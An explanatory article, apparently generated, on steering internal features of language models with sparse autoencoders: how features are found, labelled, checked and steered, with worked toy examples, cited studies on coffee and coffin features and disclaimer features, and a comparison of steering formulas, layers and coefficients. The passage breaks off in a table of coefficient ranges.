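# Steering internal features of language models: effects on style and factual accuracy

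## What a feature is and what it means to steer one

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by adjusting numbers inside the model while it runs, leaving the prompt and the trained weights unchanged. A researcher first breaks the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of directions, called features, each active on some kinds of text and not on others. One feature may respond to French, another to bridges, and another to hypothetical phrasing such as "suppose that" or "if it were". The researcher then strengthens or weakens one feature and compares the new output with the old.

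Steering may offer a way to control a model, and it also tests whether we understand the model's features. If a feature seems to track hypothetical phrasing but steering it produces no hypotheticals at any strength, either the description is wrong or the model makes little use of the feature when it writes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

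Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer $l$ adds two further vectors to it:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from the current token and the ones before it. The feed-forward block (FFN) works on one token at a time. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final token into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream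 of 4,096 numbers per token.

Every layer adds to the stream, so a researcher can add something too. A vector added after layer 16 reaches all the later layers along with the model's own contributions. It also reaches later tokens, because attention reads from earlier positions, but it can't reach earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's internal vector at the word "bar" is the same in both, because the words that settle its meaning come later.

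### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons, the individual values inside a feed-forward block, have one clear meaning, so a neuron is a natural place to look for something like "hypothetical phrasing". But according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, and many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

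Elhage, Hume and their co-authors explain this by superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, though this causes some interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs.

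They demonstrated the effect by training small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

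Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition by themselves. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a counterexample in which two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Superposition depends on the overlap between feature directions, whichever neurons they run through.

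A case from the same survey is small enough to compute by hand. Three features share a plane, with directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The inner product of any two directions is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If feature 1 has value 2 and the others are zero, the stored vector is $h = 2w_1 = (2, 0)$. We read the features back by taking the inner product of $h$ with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and then applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 2, 0, 0, so in this case the two numbers in $h$ are enough to recover all three feature values exactly.

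If feature 2 is also active, with value 1, the readout becomes 1.5, 0, 0, so feature 2 appears inactive and the value for feature 1 is too low. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel to $(0, 0)$, and no method can distinguish that from an input with no active features.

Steering one feature can also change another, as the same plane shows. If we start again from $h = (2, 0)$ and strengthen feature 2 by adding $2w_2$, the readout becomes 1, 1, 0. Feature 2 appears, as intended, but feature 1 falls from 2 to 1 because their directions overlap. Real models have many more dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller. By a classical result called the Welch bound, 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least about 0.015, compared with 0.5 in the plane. Features in a trained model may overlap by much more than this minimum.

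All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, is probably best treated as a useful simplification, since Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that it holds in many cases but not all.

### The sparse autoencoder

We were given the three directions in the plane, but nobody knows the directions in a trained model, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features in a very large pool. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a single-layer language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.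 Their equations are the standard ones.

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers. The SAE has $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the stream as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

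Each feature thus has two vectors of $D$ numbers, one for detecting it ($W^{\text{enc}}_i$) and one for writing it back ($W^{\text{dec}}_i$). The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, training can't reduce it just by shrinking $f_i$ and scaling up $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ to compensate.

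In the toy plane, the three directions sum to zero, so a decoder can rebuild $(2, 0)$ exactly from the activations $(2, 0, 0)$ or $(3, 1, 1)$. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

In the steering literature, a "feature direction" is the decoder vector scaled to length one. The rebuilt stream moves in this direction when feature $i$ increases and the other features stay fixed, so this is the natural vector to add when steering. The encoder vector is a worse choice because, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the weights of a good detector need not accurately represent what it detects. Later SAEs keep this layout but enforce sparsity differently. Top-K versions keep only the $K$ largest activations, and JumpReLU versions, such as the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Google's Gemma models, set any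 activation below a learned threshold to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals, so the features may miss as much as a third of it. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most were not simply copies of individual neurons. In a comparison judged by Claude 3 Opus, 100 random features were clearly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

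The word "feature" has changed meaning. In the toy models it stands for a real property of the input, known in advance. In SAE work it stands for a unit of the SAE, and nothing guarantees that the unit matches anything the language model itself uses. Shi and colleagues report experiments that give good reason to keep the two meanings apart. SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Their survey ranks claims about features by strength and places the claim that a feature drives behaviour near the top, above the claim that it can be read from the activations. Only an intervention such as steering can support the claim that a feature drives behaviour.

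### Difference-of-means vectors

There is an older and simpler way to get a direction. Collect a set of texts $A$ with some property and a set $B$ without it, average the model's activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B$$

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) call this method DiffMean in *LangFIR*. A researcher can add $v$ to the residual stream just as they would add a decoder direction, but $v$ has a different origin and so may contain different information. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts share and keeps everything else, including differences the researcher doesn't want. If the hypothetical texts come from philosophy essays and the factual ones from news reports, $v$ will partly represent philosophy as well as hypotheticals.

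An SAE avoids that problem because it learns its features from unlabelled text, with no contrast chosen beforehand. But someone then has to work out what each feature tracks, usually by having another model describe the texts that activate it most. Wong and colleagues had this difficulty when they searched for features specific to one language. Most of the features that were active on every sentence in a language such as Polish were also active on random strings of tokens, and many seemed to respond to punctuation or spacing. After they removed these, fewer than five features per language typically remained in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

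Neither kind of vector is always better. For controlling the output language, Wong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which DiffMean consistently beat more complex methods. But their own vectors, weighted sums of a few decoder directions, had the best average score in tests on three small open models and twelve languages.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a worksheet. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it usually answers.

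If a steered base model strays from the question, steering may not be the cause, since the unsteered model might have strayed too. The same drift in an instruction-tuned model is stronger evidence that steering caused it. Users can also get a style from an instruction-tuned model by asking for it in the prompt, which is easier than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that comparing the two methods can seem unfair to steering, because the model was trained specifically to follow such requests. Templeton and colleagues steered the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was in public use, though they state that the method also works on the base model.

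### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations

That work, published in May 2024, made feature steering widely known. One of its features was active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and Templeton and colleagues labeled it "transit infrastructure". They then clamped it, meaning they held its activation at a fixed value whatever the text, in this case five times its maximum. They asked the model for a brief answer about the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. Ronge and colleagues recount that the normal answer began "1. Walk." and the steered one "1. Walk across the bridge".

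A second feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Clamping it to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. In the same week, Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version recommended spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross it on a foggy day.

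These examples are striking, but they come from a handful of prompts that the researchers chose to show. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. They extracted features and steered with them, but the results were fragile and depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. The original examples show that strongly steering a feature can change the output in a recognisable way, but not how often it does.

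Steering a feature can change a model's style or its content. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for addition and clamped it to five times its maximum while the model read a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Steering a feature for addition or for bridges is meant to change content. Steering a feature for hypothetical phrasing or hedging (wording that weakens a claim, such as "might" or "I am not sure") is meant to change the wording but not the facts. Someone who strengthens a hedging feature wants "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to become "The capital of Australia might be Canberra", and does not want "Canberra" to become "Sydney". For these features, we need to find out both whether steering changes the wording as intended and whether it leaves the facts unchanged.

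## Finding a feature for a style and checking its label

A single SAE can hold tens of thousands of features, and perhaps only a few of them are useful for making a model hedge or write hypotheticals. Researchers look for candidates by searching automatic labels, reading the texts that activate a feature most, or comparing feature activity on texts with and without the style. All of these methods select features by when they are active, but steering depends on how a feature affects the output, and a feature that is active on hedged text may not make the model hedge.

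### Searching labels and reading texts

The public website Neuronpedia offers SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features per layer. Ronge and colleagues used these SAEs with labels from the model o4-mini and found over 150 features with "coffee" in the label. A search for "hypothetical" would also find a feature, since one label mentions "would have" and similar conditional phrases.

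A label search misses any feature whose label is wrong, and it can miss features that are easier to describe by their effect than by the texts that activate them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

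A researcher can instead read the texts directly, by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and reading from the top. But the top passages can be unrepresentative. Even if the top twenty all contain "would have", the feature may still respond weakly to past habits ("we would walk to school") or to something unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some features have additional meanings hidden in their weak activations, so it's worth reading some weakly activating passages too.

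### How a model writes and scores a label

People can't read passages for millions of features, so researchers use a language model to do it. Paulo and colleagues ran their SAEs on a sample of 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

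The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest passages, the labels were often concise and specific but didn't fit the feature's weaker activations. When they drew evenly from all activation strengths, some labels became too broad to mean much. Labels from random samples covered more of the feature's range but sometimes fit the strongest passages less well. They also expect poor labels for features that track something over a stretch longer than the 32-token window. A feature that stays active throughout a long thought experiment could be one of these.

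Some features also have few or no activating examples to read. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% were never active on the sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times.

To score a label, a second model receives it and tries to predict where the feature is active. In the older method, simulation, this model guesses the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its guesses and the real values. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests, including these two:

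- In *detection*, the scorer sees whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the activating tokens.

Running both fuzzing and detection helps. Suppose a feature is active on "might" only when the word expresses doubt, but its label is "the word 'might'". The label fits the marked tokens, so it can score well on fuzzing. It should score worse on detection, because the scorer will also pick "with all his might", where the feature is inactive.

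Two further tests measure whether the label helps a model predict the activating passages, and whether the label and those passages are close in an embedding model, which turns texts into comparable vectors. A label can pass all of these tests and still give no information about steering, because they only concern inputs. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score, which depends on what the model writes when someone steers the feature:

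$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the label and $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to it after reading the text. If that probability is 0.005 after unsteered text and 0.02 after steered text, the contribution to the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Features need to be compared at the same steering strength, measured by how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Otherwise a feature could score higher just because very strong steering made the output trivially easy to describe.

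Most published labels come from inputs alone. They're best treated as hypotheses, and Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have recommended the same.

### Ranking features by contrast

A contrast ranking doesn't need labels. It applies the DiffMean subtraction to SAE features. The researcher averages each feature's activation over texts with the style and over texts without it, then looks for the features with the largest differences. Like DiffMean, it picks up every difference between the two sets.

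Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, reduce this problem by using two comparison sets. They studied the narrow vocabulary that small instruction-tuned models use when answering introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?". For Qwen3-1.7B they generated 4,000 answers, half to introspective prompts and half to practical ones about recipes and vehicles, and sorted them into three pools:

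- Pool A had 1,633 introspective answers that used at least one of eight typical words, such as "consciousness" or "meaning".
- Pool B had 367 introspective answers that used none of them.
- Pool C had 1,994 practical answers.

Let $\bar{a}_A$, $\bar{a}_B$ and $\bar{a}_C$ be the lists of average feature activations in the three pools. Subtracting gives two lists of differences, $d = \bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B$ and $e = \bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_C$. The score of feature $i$ is

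$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_i - \mu_d}{\sigma_d} + \frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list over all SAE features. Standardising puts the two differences on the same scale, so neither dominates just because its numbers are larger.

We can try this on an invented SAE with five features. Suppose we want to find a feature for hypothetical phrasing. Pool A holds answers with hypotheticals to a set of philosophical questions, pool B holds answers without hypotheticals to the same questions, and pool C holds recipes.

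| Feature | $\bar{a}_A$ | $\bar{a}_B$ | $\bar{a}_C$ | A − B | A − C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical phrasing | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Philosophy | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| First person | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Questions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Commas | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The A − B column has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so hypothetical phrasing gets $(5-1)/2 = 2$ and every other feature gets −0.5. The A − C column has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, which gives hypothetical phrasing 0.5 and philosophy 1.5. The averages are $(2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25$ for hypothetical phrasing and $(-0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5$ for philosophy. If we had compared the philosophical answers only with recipes, the philosophy feature would have come first. Pool B prevents this because its texts are philosophical too.

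In a real SAE, most features barely differ between pools, so the standard deviation is small and the best features score far above the rest. The top feature for Qwen scored 29.49.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked whether chance could explain the ranking. They shuffled the answers among the pools 200 times and recorded the largest A − C difference each time. These differences averaged 1.43, compared with 31.55 for the real pools, and none reached 31.55. When they resampled the answers 500 times, each of the twelve main features stayed in the top 50 every time. These checks rule out chance but not confounds. If the answers with hypotheticals were also more formal, a feature for formality would pass both checks.

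The ranking also doesn't label the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read the most activating answers and labeled one highly ranked Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They later gave four of its top answers to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without saying where the answers came from. Both runs described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the answers opened with one.

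The steering results also contradicted the original label. The unsteered model produced disclaimers in 87.5% of 96 answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature reduced that figure to 34.4% and then, at twice the strength, to zero, when it should have stayed high if the label were correct. A contemplative voice replaced the disclaimers, though most of these answers were repetitive. The effect was clearer for a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, where moderate suppression caused little loss of variety. It reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of 36 answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice, which nothing in the label suggested, from 5.6% to 100%.

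These labels came from the study's own answers rather than from a large general corpus, and a larger corpus might have produced better ones.

### Coffee, coffins and exposure

The failures that Ronge and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are easier to see, because ordinary words expose them. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" is active on "coffee" but also on "coffin", and seems to track the letters "coff". Steering results support this reading. Given a prompt about five people at a funeral who lowered something, the unsteered model wrote about a coffin, but it used words like "casket" when the feature was suppressed with a negative coefficient. Because the feature does affect the output, a researcher who tested it only on drinks might think the label was correct. A feature with a label about Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

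Another feature, in layer 18, is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It is active on text about exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, which fits the label, but equally on text about a camera's exposure setting. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, a sentence about camera settings lost the word "exposure" and continued with the "way a picture looks". They leave open whether the feature mixes several concepts or the label is wrong. Either way, someone who suppresses this feature to reduce talk of hazards will also change text about photography.

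Duplicates are another problem. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in the label, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Some division is normal, since larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues saw one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE become two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the five coffee features are real subdivisions with accurate labels, each should respond most to the subject in its label.

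Ronge and colleagues tested this by choosing ten words or phrases to match each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measuring how strongly each of the five lists activated each of the five features. Only two lists activated their own feature more than the other four. The test is rough because it uses few phrases and a rescaling step that affects the comparison, but its results don't support choosing among the five features by label.

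The wine-and-coffee feature was active after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Labels are no more reliable across layers. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29, including the coffin feature, share the label "references to coffee", yet they respond to different words and have different effects when steered.

These findings all come from hand-picked examples in one model. The examples show that such failures are easy to find, but Ronge and colleagues don't claim to know how common the failures are. They also report several features whose labels, activity and steering effects matched.

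### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) presents a way to measure the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does. The method starts with the *logit lens*, which scores every token in the vocabulary by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the feature's decoder vector. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list $\ell$, the tokens that the feature would seem to promote if it acted on the output directly.

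The *input score* compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and collect the most activating token from each into a set $T$. The score is the fraction of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record its next-token probabilities with and without strong steering. In each case they find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest and compute

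$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that $|V|$ is 100,000 and that $\ell$ contains "might" and "perhaps". Without steering, the best-ranked token on the list is "perhaps", at rank 50 with probability 0.002. With steering it is "might", at rank 1 with probability 0.30. The rank factor is almost exactly 1 in both cases, so the output score is about 0.298.

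In Gemma-2-2B, a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

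Arad and colleagues then scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 features. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both. In these models, a feature whose activating words clearly match its top tokens is therefore, if anything, less likely to be useful for steering.

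Selecting features by output score helped. In one test, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each steered text. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features to 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features did not significantly improve the average. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

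Their second test, which uses the AxBench benchmark, avoids that problem. In AxBench, a language model rates steered answers for presence of the concept, fluency and how well they follow the instruction. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are increases by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published scores, which were lower than those from their own unfiltered run.

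The filter raises the average by removing features that steer badly, not by making any feature easier to steer, so it helps less if it removes the only feature you've found for hypotheticals. The score may also underrate some style features, because it counts only one token. If steering gave each of 20 hedging words a probability of 0.04, the model would produce one of them 80% of the time, yet the output score would be about 0.04. A feature that promotes "have" after "would" could also score low, because the neutral prompt doesn't end in "would".

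### Features for concepts and features for functions

A feature with a good output score on one prompt may not have the same effect on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a feature's effect varies with context. It distinguishes "value-like" features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city belongs to, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as copying an earlier word, whatever that word is.

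They used three kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. To find value-like features, they searched for the features needed to change a city's country inside the model. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks based on copying, classifying, applying made-up rules or translating, and kept the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and across at least 90% of the prompt templates.

When Hoang and colleagues switched off nine of the pointer-like features together, the model's accuracy on the classification task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine other, similarly active features lowered it by only about six points on average. Switching off pointer-like features reduced accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, by 4.3 to 82.1 points.

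Hoang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature acts as a simple control, these changes should point in roughly the same direction each time. Only three of 239 pointer-like selections passed this test. Most of the others fitted none of the patterns they looked for, and 74 had effects scattered across many directions. Among 10,632 value-like features with enough usable contexts, only 25 passed. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

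A feature for hypothetical phrasing could belong to either group. If it only promotes "would" and "might", its effect may be fairly constant. If it turns whatever claim comes next into a conditional, the affected tokens change with the sentence, because "is" has to become "would be" and "won" "would have won". Hoang and colleagues didn't test any style features, and they removed features at a single token rather than strengthening them through a whole text. Their results are a good reason to test a candidate feature on many prompts, but they don't show that style features can't be steered.

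### A checklist for a hypothetical or hedging feature

The following checks cover the failures above. They need new texts, separate from the ones that led to the candidate.

1. Separate the words from the meaning. Measure the feature on texts that share the style's typical words but not its meaning, and on texts with the meaning but not the words:

| Candidate | Words and meaning | Words only | Meaning only |
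|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | "If it were sunny, we would swim." | "As children, we would swim every day." | "Imagine a city without cars. The streets are silent." |
| Hedging | "The capital might be Canberra." | "He pushed with all his might." | "Don't quote me on this, but the capital is Canberra." |

If a feature is active on the first two columns but not the third, it tracks particular words. It may still be useful for adding "would" or "might", but its label should name those words. A feature that tracks the meaning should be active on the first and third columns but not the second.

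2. Test for grades of relevance. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels, from unrelated to coffee to clearly about it, and activity in their best coffee feature rose with each level. For hedging, the levels could run from a plain statement of fact to an explicit "I am not sure".

3. Check how often the feature is active. One Llama feature with a label about climate change was active on over 96% of tokens. Others had by far their strongest activation on the marker that opens every text. The labels gave no hint of either problem.

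4. Collect every feature in the layer with a similar label, run the same texts through all of them, and steer each one. Keep the one that behaves best, whatever its label.

5. Measure the effect on the output with several prompts, including some where a hedge or a conditional could naturally come next. Count the total probability of all the relevant words as well as that of the top one.

6. Steer in both directions and at several strengths, then have someone describe the results without knowing the label. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with strengthened answers from their "self-disclaimer" feature, two separate runs of Claude returned the same description: "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". If the description of your steered texts doesn't mention hypotheticals or hedging, reject the label, even if the feature passed every test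 on its inputs.

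## Applying the change: formula, layer and strength

After choosing a feature, a researcher has to decide how to change it, at which layer and tokens, and how strongly. Studies differ on all of these choices, so two papers that both describe "strengthening a hedging feature" may report quite different experiments.

### Four ways to change a feature

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token, $f_i(h)$ the feature's activation there, and $d_i$ its decoder vector, scaled to length one. The simplest change adds a fixed amount of the decoder vector:

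$$h' = h + c\, d_i$$

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer this way. The coefficient $c$ is the same at every steered token, whatever the text.

Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value $a$. In the SAE's weighted sum, we replace $f_i(h)$ with $a$ and keep everything else, including the part of the stream that the SAE fails to rebuild:

$$h' = h + \left(a - f_i(h)\right) d_i$$

We can also multiply the present activation by a number $m$:

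$$h' = h + (m - 1)\, f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Setting the feature to zero is the case $m = 0$:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The table shows how far each method moves the stream along $d_i$ at three tokens with different activations.

| Method | Activation 0 | Activation 3 | Activation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| Multiply by 2 | 0 | +3 | +8 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −3 | −8 |

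Multiplying and zeroing do nothing where the feature is inactive, because both changes are proportional to $f_i(h)$. For example, doubling a feature for hypothetical phrasing can strengthen a hypothetical that is already under way, but it can't start one in a plain factual passage where the feature is inactive throughout. Adding acts on every token, and so does clamping, except where the activation already equals the target. Clamping weakens the feature where its activation was above the target, as in the last column.

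Adding a negative multiple of a feature's direction is different from removing the feature. An SAE activation can't fall below zero, so a feature is fully absent when its activation is zero. If we subtract $5 d_i$ at a token where the feature is already inactive, we push the residual stream in the opposite direction, possibly to activations that ordinary text never produces. This push may have caused Gemma to answer in a collective "we" voice under a negative coefficient. The experiment doesn't show that setting the feature to zero would have had the same effect.

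It isn't always clear which method a study used. Ronge and colleagues describe their steering as the feature's normal output plus that output times the coefficient, which is multiplication. But their list of settings defines the coefficient as a multiplier of the feature vector, which corresponds to addition. Addition seems more likely, since their coffee feature changed the ending of "My favorite drink is", a prompt that doesn't mention coffee. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same feature is active on the marker that opens every text, so multiplication would have changed something too.

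### Choosing the layer

A change at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can transform it in ways that are hard to predict. A change near the end passes through few, so it mostly shifts the next-token scores directly. Ronge and colleagues report a pattern consistent with this in Llama 3.1 8B, which they describe as a qualitative impression. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early ones, and had little influence in late ones.

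Part of that pattern could come from the units of the coefficient. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length of the residual stream grows roughly in proportion to the layer number, from about 5 at layer 5 to about 30 at layer 30. A coefficient of 10 is therefore twice the length of the stream at layer 5 but a third of it at layer 30. Even if all layers were equally easy to steer, the same coefficient would do much more damage in early layers. A fair comparison has to scale the coefficient to the length of the stream at each layer.

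Some features may be better steered outside the middle layers. Arad and colleagues found features with high output scores mainly in the last third of the Gemma models' layers. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

Some style features may also be missing from earlier layers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features for Qwen's introspective vocabulary at four layers and counted how many of the top 50 were strongly active on the typical answers and much less active on the others. They found none at layer 12, but 11 each at layers 20 and 24. They steered at layer 20. The count is based on what activates the features, so it doesn't show which layer is best for steering.

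### Choosing the tokens

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add their vector at every token, including the prompt, the special markers that separate user from model, and each token the model generates. This is simple, but it changes how the model processes the question as well as how it generates the answer.

Suppose we strengthen a hedging feature and ask for the capital of Australia. If we steer the prompt, the vectors at "capital" and "Australia" change too, and later layers use the altered vectors to retrieve the answer. If the model then writes "Sydney", we can't tell whether steering distorted the representation of the question or disturbed the answer itself. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the representation of the question intact, so running both versions is useful when testing for factual side effects.

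Some features activate far more strongly on the marker at the start of the text than on ordinary words. One Llama feature, labeled "monetary values and financial information", has an activation of 156 there. Doubling it would add 156 units of its decoder vector at the marker, which every later token can attend to, and perhaps very little anywhere else. Ronge and colleagues could still steer such features in line with their labels, but found the output somewhat more erratic than with other features. Researchers who multiply or clamp a feature should check the effect at the marker or exclude the marker from steering.

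### Why coefficients don't transfer

The effect of a coefficient depends on the length of the vector it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length, or norm, of the residual stream over the tokens of six prompts and used it to choose a range of coefficients for each model.

| Model | Layer | Mean norm | Coefficient range | Largest coefficient ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1577 | ±1000 | 0.63 |
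| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 772 | ±400 | 0.52 |
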